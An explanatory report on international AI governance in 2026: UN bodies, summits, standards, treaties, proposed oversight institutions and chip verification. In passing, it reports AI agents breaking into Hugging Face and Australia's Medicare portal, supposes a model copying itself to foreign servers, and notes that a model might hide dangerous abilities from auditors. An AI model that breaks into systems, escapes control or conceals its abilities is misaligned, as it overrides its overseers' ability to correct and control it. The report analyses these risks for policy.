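Testers from several governments compare methods through an international network. About a dozen other bodies, agreements and regular meetings deal with advanced AI, and nearly all only advise, discuss or recommend. Since September 2026, a group of mostly middle-sized countries has pressed for something stronger, despite American objections.

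### Scientific advice

The UN's main source of advice is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which wrote the July report and the September brief on rogue agents. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026, with the United States and one other country voting against. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, supported by a small UN secretariat. They have also published a paper on testing models in local languages. One member, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, said models do much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to Berliner Zeitung. A model that passes a safety test in English may therefore be less safe where people use it in another language.

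The panel can't make a company hand over data or let outsiders examine an unreleased model. Just before the UN's meetings in Geneva in July, it warned that governments need evidence to regulate AI but may not get it until it is too late to act, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

The *International AI Safety Report* is older than the UN panel and covers only the risks of general-purpose AI, whereas the panel also considers the benefits and the effects on development. Governments asked for the report in 2023, and more than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the staff. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and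 co-chairs the panel, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected teams would be.

### Summits and dialogue

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety plans and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. The second promise is the closest thing to an international red line so far, but each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has crossed them.

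The later summits focused less on extreme risk. In Paris in February 2025, the hosts emphasised investment and access to AI, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 signatories, including the United States and China, endorsed a text that was mostly about sharing AI's benefits. It placed few demands on frontier developers, which probably made it easier to sign.

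The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 member states. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet again in May 2027. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined an international debate on AI. The Dialogue lets countries with no AI industry question those that have one, but it doesn't negotiate binding rules. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible".

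The same week, the UN's telecommunications agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), helped launch an AI for Good Global Commission to widen access to AI and build trust in it. Its 40 or so members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but not the American or Chinese governments. Researchers and campaigners complained in an open letter that it had no members from universities or civil society. Stokel-Walker notes that the commission copies one on broadband set up in 2010, and that a quarter of the world's people are still offline. That is a poor precedent for quick results, though building networks in poor countries is a different and much more expensive job than advising on policy.

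### Standards and testing

The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich democracies, adopted principles for trustworthy AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The principles are not binding, but they have influenced later texts. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a very similar definition of an AI system. In 2023 the G7 group of large democracies wrote a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. The OECD collects and publishes the companies' own accounts of how they follow the code, so readers can compare them, but it doesn't visit the companies to check.

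Engineers write more detailed standards through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). American and Chinese experts both sit on the two bodies' joint AI committee. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibility and reviewing risks. An independent auditor can certify that a company follows it. Outsiders can learn little from the certificate about how dangerous a particular model is, because it covers the company's procedures rather than the model's abilities.

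ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a government or customer requires them. Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, said that following international standards brings credibility and access to markets. A similar incentive makes aviation standards effective, but no major market yet excludes AI companies for ignoring an ISO standard.

The ITU also writes AI standards, and China is especially active in that work. In March 2025 the ITU adopted F.748.44, which its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking the large models on which other AI products are built. A Chinese state research academy is leading work to turn the standard into a working test system. Stokel-Walker argues that those who write the benchmarks decide what counts as safe. This is true if regulators or large buyers adopt the benchmarks, but neither has yet adopted this one. Regardless of who wrote it, a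 standard that measured only accuracy and speed would also not address loss of control.

Government testers cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name, without the word "safety", in December 2025. Its ten original members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. Members have tested models together, for example to find out whether safeguards work in different languages. The network is the most technically useful existing arrangement for frontier AI because its members include some of the few public bodies that test unreleased models, but it has no legal powers of its own.

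### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The framework convention commits states to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain, Israel, Canada and Japan have signed it. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and Albania's signature a month later brought the number of signatories to 21.

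The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The Dutch Treaty Database's mid-2026 record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists Canada, Georgia, Iceland, Israel and Japan as having signed but not ratified. The convention is therefore probably still some way from taking effect.

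Even in force, the treaty would do little about existential risk. It excludes national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly leaves out research before a system is ready for use, which is the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. States must address the risks that private companies create, but they can choose how. The parties will meet to review progress, but the treaty provides for no inspectors or fines. Hoxtell (2025) finds in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that compromises made the treaty more accessible and adaptable. He also thinks its value will depend on whether countries outside Europe ratify it, and points out that China did not take part.

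### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China sponsored the other treaty, the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization in 2025, and 29 states signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed at the end of that month, and by 9 November there were 38 founding members, according to China's foreign ministry. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India or any member of the EU. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 had nearly half of the world's population. Their share is nearer 40% by ordinary population figures.

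WAICO deals only with civilian AI, and its purposes include closing the gap in AI between rich and poor countries and addressing risks together. It will match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, train people, encourage open-source software, and coordinate national strategies and technical standards. In an analysis of the agreement, the lawyer Magliveras (2026) speculates that WAICO might one day adopt legally binding principles, but the functions he lists do not include inspecting developers or punishing members. On 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for developing countries, Yicai reported.

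A Council of all WAICO's members will take decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. The Council must try to reach consensus first, but can otherwise decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided two-thirds of the membership attends. If all 38 signatories ratify, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could carry a decision. Members will pay according to the classes they already have in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. Companies, individuals and other governments may also contribute if the Council agrees that the money won't distort WAICO's work.

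The WAICO agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, and Russia's government had accepted it by 18 November. The Russian website Klerk.ru says it takes effect on 26 November. But the site gives the same date for the Russian decree and doesn't name a third country that has ratified, so WAICO may not legally exist yet. Magliveras worries that if it starts with only three members, two would make a quorum and could take decisions in the name of a world organisation.

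Beijing describes WAICO as an answer to the needs of the Global South. At its launch, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that he also called for AI to stay under human control. He objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI and to putting one country's security above others', almost certainly with American limits on chip exports in mind. Since 2023 China has also said that AI governance should respect national sovereignty and take place within the UN. Beijing therefore supports a global institution, but so far mainly one that would spread the technology rather than restrain China's own developers.

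| Body or agreement | Who takes part | Legal force | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | None | Can't demand data |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Over 100 experts, advisers from over 30 countries | None | Risks only, no policy role |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to 193 states | None | Doesn't negotiate rules |
| AI summits | Varying governments and companies | None | Companies judge their own promises |
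| G7 code and OECD reporting | Mostly rich democracies, volunteer companies | None | No visits or checks |
| ISO, IEC and ITU standards | National experts and companies | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | No ceiling on dangerous abilities |
| Network of testing institutes | Ten founding members | None | Testing often needs consent |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories by June 2026 | Binding once in force | No inspectors, defence excluded |
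| WAICO | 38 signatories | Binding once in force | Training and coordination, civilian AI only |

### From the Nordic call to the Security Council

The call that Norway and Finland launched on 21 September 2026 contains three demands. The first is that companies develop transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, although only a government can make a test mandatory. The second is that governments coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted testing. The third is that UN members "explore" creating an international institution. It would set standards, make verification possible and call states together when AI crosses a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which specified duties begin.

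*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* had 22 original signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not of Britain, France, Japan or India, and the text stayed open for others to join. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa are represented among the signatories and also signed the WAICO agreement, so supporting the Chinese project has not stopped these governments from asking for stronger controls elsewhere.

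Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, responded at the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for frontier AI in general, including existing models. Kratsios saw no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures, and said that each country should make laws for its own people. At the same session, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for international cooperation and said that no single country or company should dominate AI.

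Kratsios did not rule out talks between governments, and within days the United States had agreed to some. After the late-September summit, the White House announced the incident channel and a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the announcement did not specify which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel will be of little use until the two governments settle both questions.

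Experts who spoke to VOA had modest hopes for the November round, which they expected around a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the channel would probably deal with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said the realistic aim was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks. A channel limited to harm that has already happened would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which did little physical or economic damage but was a useful warning.

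The American and Chinese positions are closer than they sound. Xi praises the UN and Kratsios attacks global governance, but both insist on national sovereignty. The two governments present much the same difficulty for frontier safety, because neither has offered to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. The difference between them matters more for poorer countries, which can get training and equipment through China's organisation.

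### Paris, Bridgetown and the General Assembly

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 people for a meeting in Paris. Leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone took part, along with the US treasury secretary and executives from seven AI companies, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. France did not list China among the participants. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI safety, which is more detailed than the Nordic text.

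The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports that governments, developers and researchers promised a common way of evaluating frontier models, building on the work of the testing network. The tests would focus on cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and keep them in a public collection. They also promised stronger early warning and said they would study a dedicated mechanism for cooperating on incidents.

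In the Paris Call, developers agreed to publish the known risks of their models, let qualified outsiders examine them, and set up ways to shut them down. Governments planned confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who pays when AI causes large-scale harm, including across borders. The French presidency presented the text as the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. That slightly overstates its novelty, since companies had already made safety promises in Seoul. But the Paris Call is better designed in one respect, because putting standard test results in a single public collection would let outsiders see which developers had published nothing. The promises are voluntary, and the treasury secretary's attendance does not bind the United States to carry them out.

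Two weeks later, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown with more than 250 participants. Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a shared framework for managing AI risks. He asked for independent testing of advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents. He wanted national systems to have common terms and comparable tests, but not identical laws, according to WAM (2026), the state news agency of the United Arab Emirates. Common terms matter because two testing institutes that define loss of control differently can test the same model and report different results.

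The closing statement was a political appeal, not an agreement, and there was no evidence of commitments from the United States or China. Guterres proposed a fund, starting at about $3 billion, to help poorer countries build their own expertise, but the statement named no donors. He said the UN network for this work now has 27 centres in five regions. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to find the money and hold governments to the deadline.

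Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in her country, and that any government buying AI should be able to switch it off. A contract could give Barbados that right over systems it has bought, but not over a foreign agent it never bought, such as the one that entered Australia's Medicare portal. Small countries also have little bargaining power with large suppliers, although they would have more if they bought as a group.

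The General Assembly plans to hold a meeting about AI on 15 December. It can adopt recommendations and create bodies, as it did with the scientific panel, but it cannot require a state to regulate its AI developers.

### What no body does

No international agreement in force forbids a company or government to train or release an AI model, however dangerous its abilities. The Seoul promises come closest, but a company that breaks them faces no international penalty. The EU can restrict a model, but only in its own market. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said in Geneva in July 2026 that binding global rules were essentially unachievable in the political climate at the time. The incidents at Hugging Face and Medicare had not yet become public. The calls from Norway, Paris and Bridgetown show that more leaders now want action, but the US position has changed little.

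No international body has a right to inspect AI laboratories. The AI testing network can't send anyone into one without the owner's consent. Countries also don't have to declare large training runs to an international body, so inspectors would have no list of them to start from.

Enforcement is missing too. The UN Security Council is the only existing body that can order every UN member to act, and in principle it could do so if it found that an AI system threatened international peace. But the United States and China, the two states such an order would most need to bind, can each veto it.

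Military AI falls outside nearly all of these arrangements. The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and WAICO deal only with civilian uses, the Council of Europe treaty leaves out defence, and the Bridgetown summit did not discuss military AI. Governments have held separate talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons for years and recently extended them to 2028. Those talks cover weapons that choose their own targets, but not a general-purpose model that an army trains in secret. Such a model could escape control just as a company's could, and the outside world would probably find out later than it would about a company's model.

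Suppose a Californian company discovers that one of its models has copied itself to rented servers in Brazil, Kenya and Norway. The company might warn the three governments, as OpenAI eventually warned Australia, but no international deadline would apply. The US government could tell the Chinese government through the new channel if both agreed that the incident was serious enough. Brazil and Kenya might ask WAICO for advice once it was running, and the testing institutes could study the model if the company let them. Each of the three governments could shut down the servers in its own country, but neither they nor any international body could order the company to stop running the original in California.

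## What new institutions and treaties have been proposed?

Researchers began designing institutions to fill these gaps several years before the incidents of 2026. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) collected 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models by function. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divided eight tasks, ranging from safety research to control over computer chips, among four hypothetical bodies. Five of its eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such bodies would have to oversee.

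| What the institution does | Existing example | Nearest body in Ho and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Builds scientific consensus | UN climate panel (IPCC) | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Builds political consensus and sets norms | G7, G20 | Advanced AI Governance Organization, in part |
| Coordinates policy and regulation | ICAO, FATF | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Enforces standards or restrictions | IAEA | Advanced AI Governance Organization, possibly |
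| Keeps stability and responds to emergencies | Financial Stability Board | None |
| Runs joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | AI Safety Project |
| Distributes benefits and access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative |

Ho and colleagues did not assign responsibility for AI emergencies to any institution, and Maas and Villalobos found few proposals for handling them. Maas and Villalobos suggested copying the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments wrote within five months of Chernobyl. The lack of proposals looks worse now that Australia has had to wait almost three months to hear about the Medicare breach.

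Ho and colleagues thought that only two of their eight tasks, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips, would clearly help with rivalry between states. States are also least likely to accept those two. Maas and Villalobos add that new organisations have become harder to found, because governments increasingly prefer to extend old ones and the United States prefers non-binding agreements to treaties.

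### One training run under seven designs

Suppose an American company plans to train a model with one trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Its scientists expect the model to be able to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. California would require the company to publish a safety plan, but no American official has clear legal power to forbid the training run. The main proposals differ widely in how much they would change this.

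| Design | What triggers it | Who would belong | Who could stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | A scheduled or special report | Experts from many countries | Nobody |
| Certification of regulators | Training above about 10^24 FLOP | States that want to trade in AI | The American regulator |
| Inspectorate like the IAEA | A compute or capability threshold | Ideally every state with large data centres | The agency, if it must approve runs |
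| Framework convention | A later protocol | Any UN member | Nobody until there is a protocol |
| Exclusive joint laboratory | Training above about 10^24 FLOP | States that share the laboratory | The US government, which would have banned private runs |
| Conditional treaty | An audit that finds unacceptable risk | At least the United States and China | A network of AI safety institutes |
| Prohibition | Training above 10^24 FLOP | A coalition led by the United States and China | The US government, under pressure from the others |

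Most designs that could stop the company rely on a compute threshold. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the threshold for oversight ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The lowest would cover a model small enough for a university to train, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training data. The highest equals the EU's threshold, and the company's training run would use 30 times that much compute.

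Members would also have to keep lowering any threshold they set, because the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years, according to estimates cited by Ho and colleagues. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted a treaty with the lowest threshold, wanted members to meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, thought revisions might be needed every couple of months, which would be very fast for a conference of states.

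### Panels and certificates

Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, which would bring experts together to agree on what advanced AI can do and how to manage it. The UN has since set up a scientific panel that follows much of this design. Geoff Mulgan and colleagues proposed going further with a Global AI Observatory, which would keep a standard database of incidents and a registry of the most important AI systems. If the registry included planned models, outsiders could learn of a company's training run before it began and publish a warning, though the company could ignore it.

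Huw Roberts argues that AI is not ready for a body like the IPCC, which was created after almost two decades of international assessments. A recent IPCC report had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, and the body of research on the risks of advanced AI is far smaller. That gap is a good reason to doubt that a panel can settle how likely a catastrophe is, but it matters much less for narrower questions, such as whether one model can break into a network.

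In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify national regulators, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits aviation authorities. The organisation would set minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether governments enforced them. Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified countries and goods made with uncertified AI, and could refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries. Each government would inspect its own companies, so fewer foreigners would see their secrets. The organisation could do the monitoring for governments that lacked the staff.

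The company would deal only with an American regulator. If that regulator approved the run in breach of the international standard, the organisation could withdraw the country's certificate, and other states would then have to give up American models that their own businesses rely on. Many would hesitate, whereas Japan and South Korea could turn away Thai airlines with little harm to themselves. Customs officers would also struggle to apply the rule, because they can identify an aircraft by its registration number but can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. Certification therefore seems more useful against a small country that offers to host a careless developer than against the two countries where the leading developers are, and it would not cover military AI.

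### An IAEA for AI

The best-known proposal came from an AI developer. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman and two colleagues wrote that superintelligence would probably need an international authority like the IAEA. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and limit how widely they released a model. Projects far below the frontier would be exempt. They also wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how.

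The powers OpenAI listed for its proposed authority do not clearly include forbidding a training run, so the authority might let a company train a model and then restrict its release. The campaign group PauseAI proposes an agency whose approval would be required for every new training run above a certain size. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman proposes an agency with narrower red lines, against autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and systems that people might be unable to contain. It would also trace the makers of rogue AI and warn governments of emergencies. Alexey Turchin and colleagues described a UN-backed agency with so much control that they compared it to a world government.

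The idea returned to diplomacy in September 2026, when Norway and Finland jointly appealed for an institution that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). A candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general also wanted AI regulated like nuclear weapons, as Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru that such an agency was unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control.

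Bill Drexel and Michael Depp, two critics quoted by Maas and Villalobos, think states would find inspections prohibitively difficult to negotiate even if they worked technically. Other critics they quote note that the IAEA needed 40 years to acquire its present inspection powers, while AI developers release new models every few months. Ian Stewart would rather copy the IAEA's advisory missions, in which experts review a country's nuclear security at its government's invitation. Governments would accept these missions far more readily than mandatory inspections, but a government with something to hide would not request one.

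Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, opposes central control over frontier models because he fears it would entrench the strongest laboratories and reward anyone willing to steal from them. His argument applies most to rules about who may use a powerful model. An agency that only checked whether laboratories could contain their tests would concentrate much less power.

### A framework convention

Like Singapore, Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues have proposed a framework convention. Their draft outline has nine possible protocols, covering shared benefits, risks and fair decision-making. Villalobos and Maas also favour this form because it can be vague on points where states disagree and specific elsewhere. To keep it from becoming too broad, they advise listing the protocols at the start, with a deadline for negotiating each one, according to Scholefield and colleagues. They would also settle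 the method of verification at the start and offer members economic benefits.

If such a convention took effect tomorrow, the company could begin its run the same day. How much that matters depends on how soon a strict protocol follows. Governments added the Montreal Protocol to the ozone convention after 30 months. They signed the climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol took effect only in 2005, and the United States never joined it. AI looks more like climate than ozone, because frontier models lack the kind of cheap substitute that CFCs had.

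Guterres's call for a shared framework within a year could lead to a convention, although he has not said it must be a treaty. On 24 November he told the Security Council that the framework needed independent oversight and that governments should hold AI companies to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Participants in his Bridgetown summit proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors for poorer countries (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Such access could be one of the economic benefits that Villalobos and Maas have in mind. After similar speeches in September, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the calls but said the urgency required practical solutions (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026).

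Many Chinese researchers also want the UN at the centre. The most detailed recent proposal is the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), posted to a preprint server in November 2026. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the work. It calls for a UN-centred system with clear responsibilities, wide representation and real authority. Contributors came from Alibaba, Tencent and state-owned telecoms companies as well as universities, so the text is probably closer to official policy than an independent academic proposal would be.

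The paper treats export controls on technology as part of the problem, describing them as zero-sum thinking that weakens other countries' ability and willingness to cooperate. Trager and many other Western researchers, by contrast, see control over chips as one of the best ways to enforce an agreement. Both sides could sign a framework convention without resolving this disagreement, but they could hardly write an effective protocol on compute.

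### A joint laboratory

Two different ideas go by the name "CERN for AI". In the first, countries pool money for research while others continue their own AI work. Philipp Slusallek, who runs a German AI research centre, wants an open laboratory where data and knowledge are shared freely. The open-source group LAION asked in 2023 for a public facility with 100,000 advanced chips. Elon Musk's company xAI assembled that many the following year. Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project would study only safety, using models that companies lend it. None of these laboratories could stop a company from building a dangerous model, and an open one might make the danger worse by publishing methods that others could use to build the same model.

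The second idea is to give one laboratory exclusive rights to the most advanced work. Miotti's Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only place in the world allowed to train models above a set threshold, which he and Wasil put at 10^24 FLOP. It would share discoveries only after showing they were safe. The company would have to cancel its run, and its researchers could continue only if the consortium hired them. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty is stricter. It would reserve models above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and ban everyone, including the laboratory, from training anything above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The company's model would use 12 times that much compute, so not even the laboratory could train it.

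A monopoly would end the race between companies and let its staff take their time. But it would give one organisation the most powerful technology, and anyone who controlled that organisation or stole its technology would have no rival. Member governments would also have to shut down work that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into. Daniel Dewey, who modelled a similar monopoly on the Baruch Plan, conceded that it might be politically impossible.

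Jointly run safety research is more realistic, but Ho and colleagues worry that companies might not give it enough access to their models, and that it would draw safety researchers away from where they are most useful. Kaushik and Korda point out that the Manhattan Project had a single goal, whereas researchers do not agree on what would make AI safe.

### A treaty with a condition

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would let frontier training continue until auditors found the risk unacceptable. Developers above a compute threshold would face audits of the model itself, protection against theft, and the company's risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause. A government that doubts the danger would give up little by signing, because it expects that auditors will never find the risk unacceptable.

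The company could start its training run. The institutes would probably have to test the model during training, and would order a halt if it came too close to the agreed danger point. By then the dangerous abilities would be partly developed, and a capable enough model might hide them.

The design depends on tests that are not yet good enough. Britain's institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that does well may still be of little help to a novice in a laboratory. He suggests trials that would convince a sceptical official, such as giving a model to some novices but not others and comparing how far they get.

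Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove safety. When the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is, a company could continue under Righetti's assumption but would have to stop under Miotti and Wasil's proposal. Miotti and Wasil admit that nobody can yet fully explain how a large model reaches its conclusions, so their standard, applied strictly, would come close to a ban.

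Trust between the institutes is another difficulty. The American institute might be the only one with the security clearance to examine an American model closely. China would then have to accept its verdict, and the United States would have to accept a Chinese verdict in return. Each government would suspect the other's testers of favouring their own companies.

OpenAI proposed something close to this design on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what a model does. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,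 had asked developers to agree on the improvements in monitoring that each threshold would require, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In September, he had said that laboratories could not deal with the risks alone, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*.

As a common measure of progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

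Perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text and divides it into tokens the same way. But it misses much of what makes a model dangerous. Developers can make a finished model far more capable of a cyberattack by training it to act as an agent or giving it better tools, without improving its perplexity. OpenAI would also use other tests, and would have to rely mostly on those.

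Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman had at least proposed an international inspectorate in 2023. Like a conditional treaty, the new proposal sets a condition for action, but it gives nobody the job of deciding when that condition has been met, so the company in the example would still judge its own run. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want shared limits, since it says that pausing its own work in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

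### A ban on superintelligence

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft agreement to prevent anyone from building it until it can be built safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, is thought to have needed roughly 20 times the first limit. People could keep using existing models.

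Members would move all but small groups of advanced chips into registered buildings and let inspectors monitor their use. They would also outlaw research that could lead to superintelligence with less computing power, because better algorithms could otherwise get around the limit on computing power. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the draft because, unlike the controls on physical chips, it would have to cover what scientists write and discuss, and officials would have to decide which ordinary software improvements were too dangerous to publish.

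The planned run would be 300 times over the limit, and the US government would have to stop it. If it refused, other members could respond with measures up to sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. That threat might deter a small state, but carrying it out against the United States or China could start the nuclear war that other rules are meant to prevent. The hope is presumably that both powers would fear superintelligence too much ever to test the threat, but the draft concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

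The governments that have asked for stronger controls are still far from supporting a ban. The leaders who signed the Nordic call in September 2026 want human control over AI but reject a slowdown in research, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026). A ban would stop most frontier training. Its supporters reply that a halt under a conditional treaty may come too late, because nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a system that people can't control. If they are right, a ban is the only one of the seven designs that leaves a wide margin for error, but it would also sacrifice the most if the danger turned out to be small.

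## Could compliance be verified?

A ban on large training runs would not protect anyone for long if one government secretly continued them. Weaker agreements also need some way to check compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four questions: whether a country's declared data centres do the work it reports, whether that work follows the rules, whether those data centres also do unreported work, and whether the country has large data centres it has not declared.

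To verify compliance, inspectors would have to trace chips, find data centres, check training runs, test what models can do and learn how companies use them internally. Methods for the first two tasks are much further advanced than those for the rest. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever task inspectors do worst, so doing the others well wouldn't make up for doing that one badly.

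### Tracing the chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A registry could track each new chip from the factory to a data centre, and inspectors could check a random sample. The records would identify a company's customers but would contain no information about its models.

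Records of chips already sold have large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them but located the data centres of only 15% of the total, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

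A chip can also help to show where it is. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a limit on the distance:

Maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

A reply after one millisecond puts the chip within 150 km. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as new, non-invasive and capable of giving high confidence. Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

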